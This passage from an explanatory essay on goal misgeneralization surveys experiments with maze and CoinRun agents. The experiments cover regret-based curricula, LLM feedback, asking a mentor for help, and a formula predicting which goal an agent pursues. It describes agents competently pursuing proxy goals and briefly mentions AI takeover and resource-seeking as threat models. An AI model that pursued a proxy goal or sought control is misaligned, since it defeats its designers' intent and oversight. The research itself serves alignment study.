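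Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary pick the levels where the agent scores lowest, and it filled its collection with impossible levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the stored levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of levels from the ordinary generator. Agents trained this way did badly even in normal levels. Picking levels by regret avoids this problem because no agent can do better in an impossible level, so the regret there is zero.

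### How PLR and ACCEL find revealing levels

In practice, training can't search every possible level for the worst one, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Other researchers had developed both methods mainly to train more capable agents.

Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments. It draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent then trains on the stored levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, a rare level with the cheese away from the corner should get a high estimate, so the agent will train on it many times instead of once.

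ACCEL does the same but also edits the levels it has stored. It might add a wall, remove another and move the mouse's starting point, then keep the new version if the estimated regret is high. This lets it make many similar levels from one distinguishing level. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL needed an existing one to start from.

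The researchers compared both methods with simply drawing levels at random from a fixed distribution. They used three gridworlds based on the Procgen experiments, each with mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

| Gridworld | Most training levels | Rare training levels | Share of rare levels that random drawing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
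| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

They varied the share of rare levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on rare levels. When the share was below the value in the last column, agents trained on randomly drawn levels did worse on the intended goal. These agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the test levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They had therefore kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

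The regret-based methods usually needed fewer rare levels to teach agents the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were rare, and some did so with a smaller share. As the theory predicts, they selected distinguishing levels more often than random drawing did, except in one set of Keys and Chests runs.

Longer training on randomly drawn levels did not fully substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, when rare levels made up much less than 0.1% of the total, agents trained on random levels for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than agents trained with most regret-based methods did within 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long for the same number of training steps, because the agent also had to play levels just to estimate its regret. That extra time seems modest if the alternative is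 an agent with the wrong goal.

Neither method always came close to the theoretical guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese square by square around one maze and found "blind spots" where some trained agents didn't go to it. PLR can only replay levels that the generator has produced, so when training included no distinguishing levels, it had none to select.

ACCEL could overcome this in a separate experiment, where one of its edits put the cheese in a random place or changed the number of keys and chests. It then filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the original training distribution contained none. The designers did not have to guess that the agent would learn to seek the corner, but they did have to let ACCEL change the position of the cheese.

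### The proxy has to be tempting

An additional experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that rarity is only part of the explanation. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The cheese had one grid, but they gave the dish six identical ones to make the dish easier to learn from.

With one grid instead of six, even agents trained on randomly drawn levels became fairly robust, including when only a small share of the levels were distinguishing levels. Adding copies made these agents much more likely to go for the dish, while the regret-based methods remained about as effective as before.

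The dish copies give the network no new information. They only change how prominent the proxy is, so their effect is direct evidence that prominence affects which goal an agent learns. We also shouldn't treat 1% or 10% as a general threshold, because the required share depends on the game, the length of training, and how the agent observes its world.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could compute this for their small mazes. For Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. With these exact values, ACCEL was robust in all three gridworlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

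Nobody can do this for a complex 3D world. A more practical estimate is the highest return the agent has ever got in a level minus its current average return there. This works if the agent occasionally succeeds by luck. For example, a mouse that usually ignores the cheese may bump into it once, which shows that a higher return is possible.

In Keys and Chests, such luck is less likely. Suppose an agent in a level with ten keys and three chests spends so long collecting keys that it only ever opens one chest. Its best and average returns are both about 1, so its estimated regret is about 0. If it could have opened all three chests, its true regret is about 2. The method would therefore discard a level that the agent needs for training.

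With this estimate, ACCEL did worse in Keys and Chests than drawing levels at random. It also did worse than PLR, apparently because its edits produced more of the levels that the estimate wrongly favored. A more flexible adversary therefore helps only if it has a reasonably good measure of what the agent is missing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that more capable learning systems could also serve as adversaries that are better at finding or creating rare situations where an agent goes wrong. If so, goals might become more reliable as capabilities improve, contrary to the trend claim. But the Keys and Chests result shows that this improvement isn't automatic, because the adversary needs to recognize a missed opportunity that the agent itself may never have taken.

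### What the method assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their approach assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the method finds them, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

A simulator can often satisfy the first assumption, since it can create situations that would be rare or dangerous in reality. But some situations may be impossible to simulate convincingly. Carlsmith gives the example of a powerful AI's first real chance to take control, which developers could not safely rehearse.

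The second assumption may be harder to satisfy. Suppose a designer has only ever seen cheese on a dish and writes a program that rewards the mouse for touching the dish. This works in nearly every training level. When an adversary separates the cheese from the dish, the program still rewards the mouse for going to the dish, so the calculated regret is zero and the adversary doesn't detect the error. If the reward is wrong, a stronger adversary will train the agent more thoroughly to pursue the wrong goal.

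When designers write a reward, they often think least about the rare levels that best reveal a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in these levels and encourage the agent to behave safely there.

### Would this work in open-ended training?

An automatic curriculum already chose the training tasks for DeepMind's open-ended agents. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA's curriculum included a version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). If some tasks in the pool had exposed a proxy goal, this curriculum might have selected them often.

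It might not have found all of them, though, because it relied on AdA's prediction errors to estimate regret. An agent with a wrong goal could fail to earn reward in a level and correctly predict this, so its prediction error would be low although its regret was high.

The original XLand agents trained with a different filter, which may have had a worse side effect. According to Stooke and colleagues, it rejected tasks where the agent did not reliably beat a player that acts at random, as too hard to learn from. But a skilled agent with the wrong goal can also fail to beat random play, so the filter may have removed tasks that could have corrected the agent's goal.

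An XLand agent might learn to go to the nearest purple object whenever its goal mentions a purple cube. This might work well enough in most worlds, but in a world where a purple sphere was closer than the cube, the agent would go to the sphere and stay there for the rest of the episode. It would score 0, and a random player would score 0 or a few points. The filter would reject the task as too hard, although the agent could easily have walked to the cube. A method that estimated regret accurately would give the task high priority.

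This effect is inferred from the filter's rules. DeepMind did not measure it, and other parts of the training would have worked against it. An agent that made this mistake only sometimes could still pass the filter, depending on the thresholds. DeepMind also regularly compared its agents on a separate set of validation tasks, which it did not filter by each agent's current performance. An agent whose proxy failed in many of those tasks would have tended to lose out to one with a better goal. The filter's effect would probably be greatest for proxies that fail in few tasks but fail every time in those tasks.

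An experimenter could test this with little compute by training agents with and without XLand's filter in the gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, then comparing the agents' goals. The experimenter would also record how many levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy were rejected by the filter. If it rejects more of these levels as agents get better at pursuing the proxy, it would improve their capabilities while removing the training that could correct their goal.

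The filter and the practical regret estimate have a similar weakness. Both use what the agent has managed to do in a level to estimate what is possible there, so an agent that never goes for the cheese can look the same as one that can't reach it.

### Asking a person or a language model which goal is right

When two goals fit the training equally well, the agent needs additional information to learn which one is correct. That information doesn't have to be rewards in new levels.

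Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm on CoinRun that finds possible reward rules and lets a person choose between them. To find the rules, it needs some images from the new kind of level, so the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins for 50 steps each, without receiving any reward. The algorithm produced one rule that rewarded reaching the right-hand end and another that rewarded getting the coin. The person only had to compare one example image for each rule.

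A "prudent" version worked without the person's choice and tried to satisfy both rules on average. It got the coin in 65.4% of new levels, about halfway between the standard agent's 59.1% and the 71.7% reached with that choice. So an agent that doesn't know which goal is right can still do better if it knows there are two possibilities.

The algorithm is proprietary to a company, Aligned AI, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds the rules. The test also covered only one game, with two fairly obvious candidate rules. In a more complex environment, thousands of rules might fit the training data, and the right one might not be among those the algorithm finds.

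A language model can supply some of the same judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained agents in mazes with cheese placed in a region at the top right. After two-thirds of the training, they showed examples of an agent's behavior to GPT-4 Turbo, which is much weaker than today's best models. In 80% of queries, its answers included the possibility that the agent was learning to reach that region instead of the cheese.

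The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between pairs of its attempts. They used 1,800 pairs to train a reward model, a network that predicts which attempt GPT-4 Turbo would choose. This reward model replaced the game's reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes.

The agents found cheese in new places more often than ordinary agents for seven of the ten region sizes, and about equally often for the other three. The improvement was greatest at size 4. The method did not help at size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner during training, so the reward model could never penalize an agent for going to the corner and missing the cheese.

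The method therefore doesn't need a correct game reward in new levels, but it still needs training levels where the proxy sometimes fails. It made less difference for larger regions because the ordinary agents were already learning to find the cheese. The researchers describe training only one agent of each kind for each region, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

GPT-4 Turbo solved only 10% of the mazes it was given, all of them needing three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time. This supports Millidge's point that judging an outcome is often easier than achieving it. It doesn't show that the trained agent will adopt the judge's goal, and at size 1 the agent did not.

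### Does an agent know when to ask for help?

Designers could let an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations instead of correcting its goal in training. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the second acted as the expert and chose the first agent's next action.

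They tried five ways of deciding when to ask, all based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Over 1,000 levels with moved coins, every version did better than the agent alone, even when it asked very rarely. But the agent seldom asked when it reached the coin. It mostly asked after it had run past the coin and reached the far wall.

This makes sense if the agent was not uncertain about going right. The level was of a familiar kind, with familiar pits and monsters, and the agent's learned behavior worked until it reached the end. Uncertainty about what to do next can indicate a lack of skill, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal may have very little uncertainty.

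Trinh and colleagues next had the agent ask the expert for help when a program detected unusual observations. The program worked better on the agent's internal activity than on the game's images, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. Even so, the best version did only about as well as asking at random moments. Random requests worked surprisingly well, probably because many came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the coin.

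To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two further systems on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the expert. This would be unrealistic in practice, since designers usually don't have those levels in advance. Both systems did far better than asking at random, but they learned different strategies:

| What the system sees | Asks when the coin is in view | Asks when it is not |
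|---|---|---|
| The game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The system given the image learned to ask the expert about the coin, while the one given only the agent's internal activity tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were and where the expert could choose a good jump. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, but it fits the earlier finding that the CoinRun critic gave the same value to situations with and without a coin.

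If that is right, no method that relies only on this agent's internal activity can detect that the coin has moved. But Mini and colleagues' maze agent, whose cheese had varied a little in training, did track cheese outside its training region. A little variation might therefore be enough for an agent to ask for help at the right time, even if correcting the goal takes more. One could test this by repeating the help experiment with CoinRun agents trained on different shares of moved coins, and checking whether agents start to ask for help at the coin at a smaller share than they need to reliably go for it on their own.

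## Can we predict which goal an agent will pursue in new situations?

If designers could predict which goal their training will produce, they could more easily correct an agent's goal or know when the agent needs help. Langosco and colleagues left for future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

In May 2026, Brown and Young tested how maze agents choose between goals outside their training distribution. The agents chose quite consistently, and the researchers could partly predict the choices from the agents' training. If goals were simply tied to the training distribution, these choices should have been erratic. For example, an agent trained only to reach a red cross would then have no reason to choose consistently between a blue ring and a green diamond.

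### Choosing between two objects

Each maze is a grid of 8 by 8 squares, about a fifth of them walls. In the basic training, the maze contains a single object with a fixed color and shape, such as a red cross. The agent gains a point for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. The 12 possible objects combine three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

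Brown and Young trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This gave them 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in all. For a second analysis, they added 190 agents whose training included distractors, which are objects that give no reward, bringing the total to 298.

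Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added the color green and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For most of these pairs, training had not established which object was correct.

To check for consistency, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that chess federations use to rate players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is then:

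P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the scores of goals A and B. If the scores are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of pursuing either goal, and if one leads by 400 points, the agent has about a 91% chance of pursuing that one. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black pluses, and black pluses to red crosses.

The scores, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over the larger set of agents. Guessing would be right about half the time.

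The agents were consistent, but they didn't pursue every object. Brown and Young also scored the outcome of reaching neither object, and the average object scored lower. Agents trained on a greater variety of colors and shapes pursued more objects.

### What the choices depended on

Shape usually outweighed color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But this depended on the features, since an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black.

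Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, neither of which was rewarded in the second stage. The same pattern held on average across the agents trained in two stages.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The first agent already pursued red objects, so it could do fairly well in the second stage without learning anything about crosses. The training curves fit this explanation. Scores often dropped when the object changed, but some agents' scores did not drop, because the new object had a feature they already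 pursued.

The order of training therefore mattered when the objects shared a feature. Crosses often had a much lower value for agents that met them in the second stage than for agents that met them in the first. When the two objects had nothing in common, reversing the order made little difference.

### A formula for learning goals

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes the agent's preferences with ten numbers, the latent variables, instead of the 4.8 million parameters of the agent's network. The latent variables determine a value for each color and shape, and the value of an object, such as a red cross, is the sum of the values of its color and shape.

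If the agent is in a maze with one object of value v, the model gives the probability that it reaches the object as:

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Simulated training raises v until it reaches a target, 1/τ. The number τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue the object they train on, so a smaller τ means a higher target. If each stage continues until the value reaches its target, its effect on the latent variables is:

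w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ·S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

Here w is the list of latent variables, and φ lists the features of the training object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The saliency matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. The numerator is the gap between the target and the object's current value. The rest of the formula divides that gap among the latent variables.

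Many combinations of latent variables would give the training object its target value, and together they form a flat surface in the space of all combinations. Training projects the agent onto this surface by moving it to the nearest point. This changes the agent's preferences only as much as the new object requires, so old preferences persist.

### How an agent can prefer its old goal

Consider an idealized agent for which all features are equally salient and don't affect each other. Every feature starts at zero, and the target value is 4. The numbers are illustrative and are not measurements from the experiment. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring:

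| | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross in total | Red ring in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After training on the red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

In the first stage, the red cross has to gain 4 points of value, which red and cross share equally. The red ring starts the second stage worth 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more, so red and ring gain 1 each. The value of crosses stays at 2 because the agent never meets one in this stage.

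The agent now values the red cross at 5 and the red ring, which it was most recently rewarded for reaching, at only 4. Under the model, the agent will reach the ring 98% of the time in a maze with just the ring, so its designers would see no problem. In a maze with both objects, the agent will go to the cross about 73% of the time and the ring about 27%.

An agent trained only on the red ring would value red and ring at 2 each. The two-stage agent values red more and ring less, so this calculation reproduces all three effects Brown and Young found. It also reproduces the effect of order. Swapping the stages would give a red ring worth 5 and a red cross worth 4, whereas training on a red cross and a blue ring in either order would leave both at 4.

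The real agents' features were not equally salient. In the fitted model, the target is about 1.4 and the features start with negative values. With these figures, the formula still gives the red cross a higher value than the red ring after the same two stages, about 2.2 compared with 1.4.

Designers could change this result by including the red cross as a distractor in the second stage. The formula for training with a distractor has an extra term that lowers the value of the distractor's features. In the idealized case, the feature values after the second stage would then be about 3.3 for ring, −1.0 for cross and 2.3 for red, so the agent would value the red ring at about 5.6 and the red cross at about 1.3. A maze with both objects is a distinguishing level, the kind that regret-based training is designed to find automatically.

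### How well does the formula predict?

Elo scores summarize many observed choices by an agent. Predicting those choices from a description of the agent's training is harder. Brown and Young fitted a single model with 57 parameters to all 298 agents and compared it with simpler versions. The table shows each version's average error in the predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence (lower is better). For the last column, they fitted each version only to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two.

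| Version of the model | Error, fitted to all agents | Error, predicting two stages from one |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Ignores effects between different features | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A designer who knew only the agent's most recent training would predict its behavior considerably worse than one who knew its whole training history. The order of the training stages mattered much less overall, although it had clear effects when objects shared a feature. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

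The full model predicted the preferred object 88% of the time when near-ties were excluded. This fell to 79% when the choice rates also excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. Some of the remaining error comes from the assumption that an object's value is the sum of its color and shape values. Giving each object its own score for each agent fits the choices better than any such sum can, so some agents must value particular combinations of color and shape more or less than that sum.

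The experiment covers one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it sees. They argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for this. Their argument seems reasonable for averages, such as the persistence of early goals, but much weaker for claims about a single agent.

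### Why do some agents follow color and others shape?

The preference for shape is surprising because the earlier maze agent seemed to follow color. After training on a yellow line, that agent usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Looking at what each agent could see helps reconcile the two results.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* found a problem with the earlier test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear completely in about half of the levels examined and the gem in only about a fifth. When the agent seemed to choose the gem over the line, it may therefore sometimes have been unable to see the line.

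Even when both objects were visible, they took up between one and four pixels in the largest mazes, too few to show much of their shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, every square is 16 pixels wide, so a cross looks quite different from a ring. This difference in resolution could explain much of the disagreement, but no one seems to have tested that by running the same agents at several resolutions.

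A network also receives color as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. To test whether this matters, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained 100 agents to find the yellow line in a simpler maze where the objects were always visible, changing only the random seed.

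Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But given a choice between the gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Someone who tested only one of these agents could have concluded that such agents follow shape or that they follow color, depending on the seed. The agents had probably learned to rely on different color channels. In a version with plain black backgrounds, how strongly agents preferred green lines to red ones explained a little over half of the variation among them in preference between the gem and the red line.

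The color channels don't fully explain which goal an agent will pursue. A red line on a black background is visible only in the red channel, so agents trained on it should all have learned the same thing. Yet when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not say why.

Training tasks also affect the preference. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a 3D room to approach whichever of two objects matched a word. Some words named colors, some named shapes, and a few were ambiguous, such as "dax", which always went with a black pencil. The researchers then gave the agents the word "dax" and a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork.

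Agents that had learned eight color words chose by color, whether they had learned eight shape words or none. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no color words chose by shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that color is the default because it is directly available in the pixels, and they attribute the shape preference to the training data more than to the network. Both teams used convolutional networks, the standard kind for processing images, but Brown and Young attribute the preference in their own agents to the inductive bias of these networks.

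Simplicity alone doesn't predict which goal an agent will pursue. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, points out that a network can identify a color from a single pixel, while recognizing a shape is much harder. If simplicity decided the goal, Brown and Young's agents should have favored color. Inductive bias seems to depend on the whole setup, including the resolution, background, other objects and earlier tasks. A designer therefore can't rely on existing findings about whether networks prefer shape to predict what a new agent will prefer.

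### When does an early goal disappear?

Early goals lasted in Brown and Young's experiment, but a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in an empty room first headed for the corner and later gave up that goal. The difference likely arose because going to the corner kept reducing the mouse's reward whenever the cheese was elsewhere, while a preference for crosses doesn't reduce an agent's reward in mazes that contain only a red ring.

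Elliott and colleagues derive a rule for when their idealized learner should switch from a simple policy to a more complex one that earns more. The switch comes at about n episodes, where:

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret)

The average difference in measured complexity between the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice was about 203. If going to the corner reduced the reward by 0.1 points per episode, the formula would place the switch at about 20,000 episodes; if it reduced the reward by 0.01 points, at about 250,000. These figures show how a goal that is only slightly wrong could last much longer than one that is badly wrong, but they are not predictions for the actual mouse, which learned by a different process.

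The stages the mouse went through in training also depended on the discount factor, which designers might choose for other reasons. With a discount factor of 0.98 and the cheese in a random square in 60% of episodes, the mouse usually had a stage of taking the shortest path to the corner. With a factor of 0.99, which discounts delayed rewards less, it went directly from drifting up and left to seeking the cheese.

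Research on supervised learning, in which networks learn from labeled examples, suggests the same. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the data, which involves a similar trade-off, and shows that the amount of training data affects which feature a network relies on.

Ngo and colleagues expect varied training to make acquiring resources a goal in itself, and simplicity could also strengthen this tendency. Elliott and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a general habit of acquiring resources or control may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, so training might favor the habit even where it gets somewhat less reward.

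### A goal can generalize and still be wrong

The agent that prefers the red cross has preferences that extend to objects and combinations it has never seen. These preferences are mostly consistent, and a fairly simple formula predicts many of them. An agent whose goal was confined to its training mazes would instead wander or choose at random. People often say that the goal of an agent like this one failed to generalize, which is imprecise, because its preferences carry over to new situations but their match with what the designers wanted does not.

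This also qualifies Soares's claim that what a competent system optimizes for is a free parameter. In these mazes, the agent's goal depended on which features it could easily detect and what it had learned to value before, so it was not arbitrary. But neither of those depends on what the designers intended, so his worry that nothing makes the agent learn the intended goal remains.

Theory gives a reason to expect this difference between skills and goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) discusses a result by Richens and Everitt, who proved that an agent that stays capable across enough changes to its environment must have learned how causes and effects work there. Their proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't rule out a proxy goal. From an agent's robust skill, we can therefore infer something about what it has learned about the world, but much less about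 what it will use that knowledge to do.
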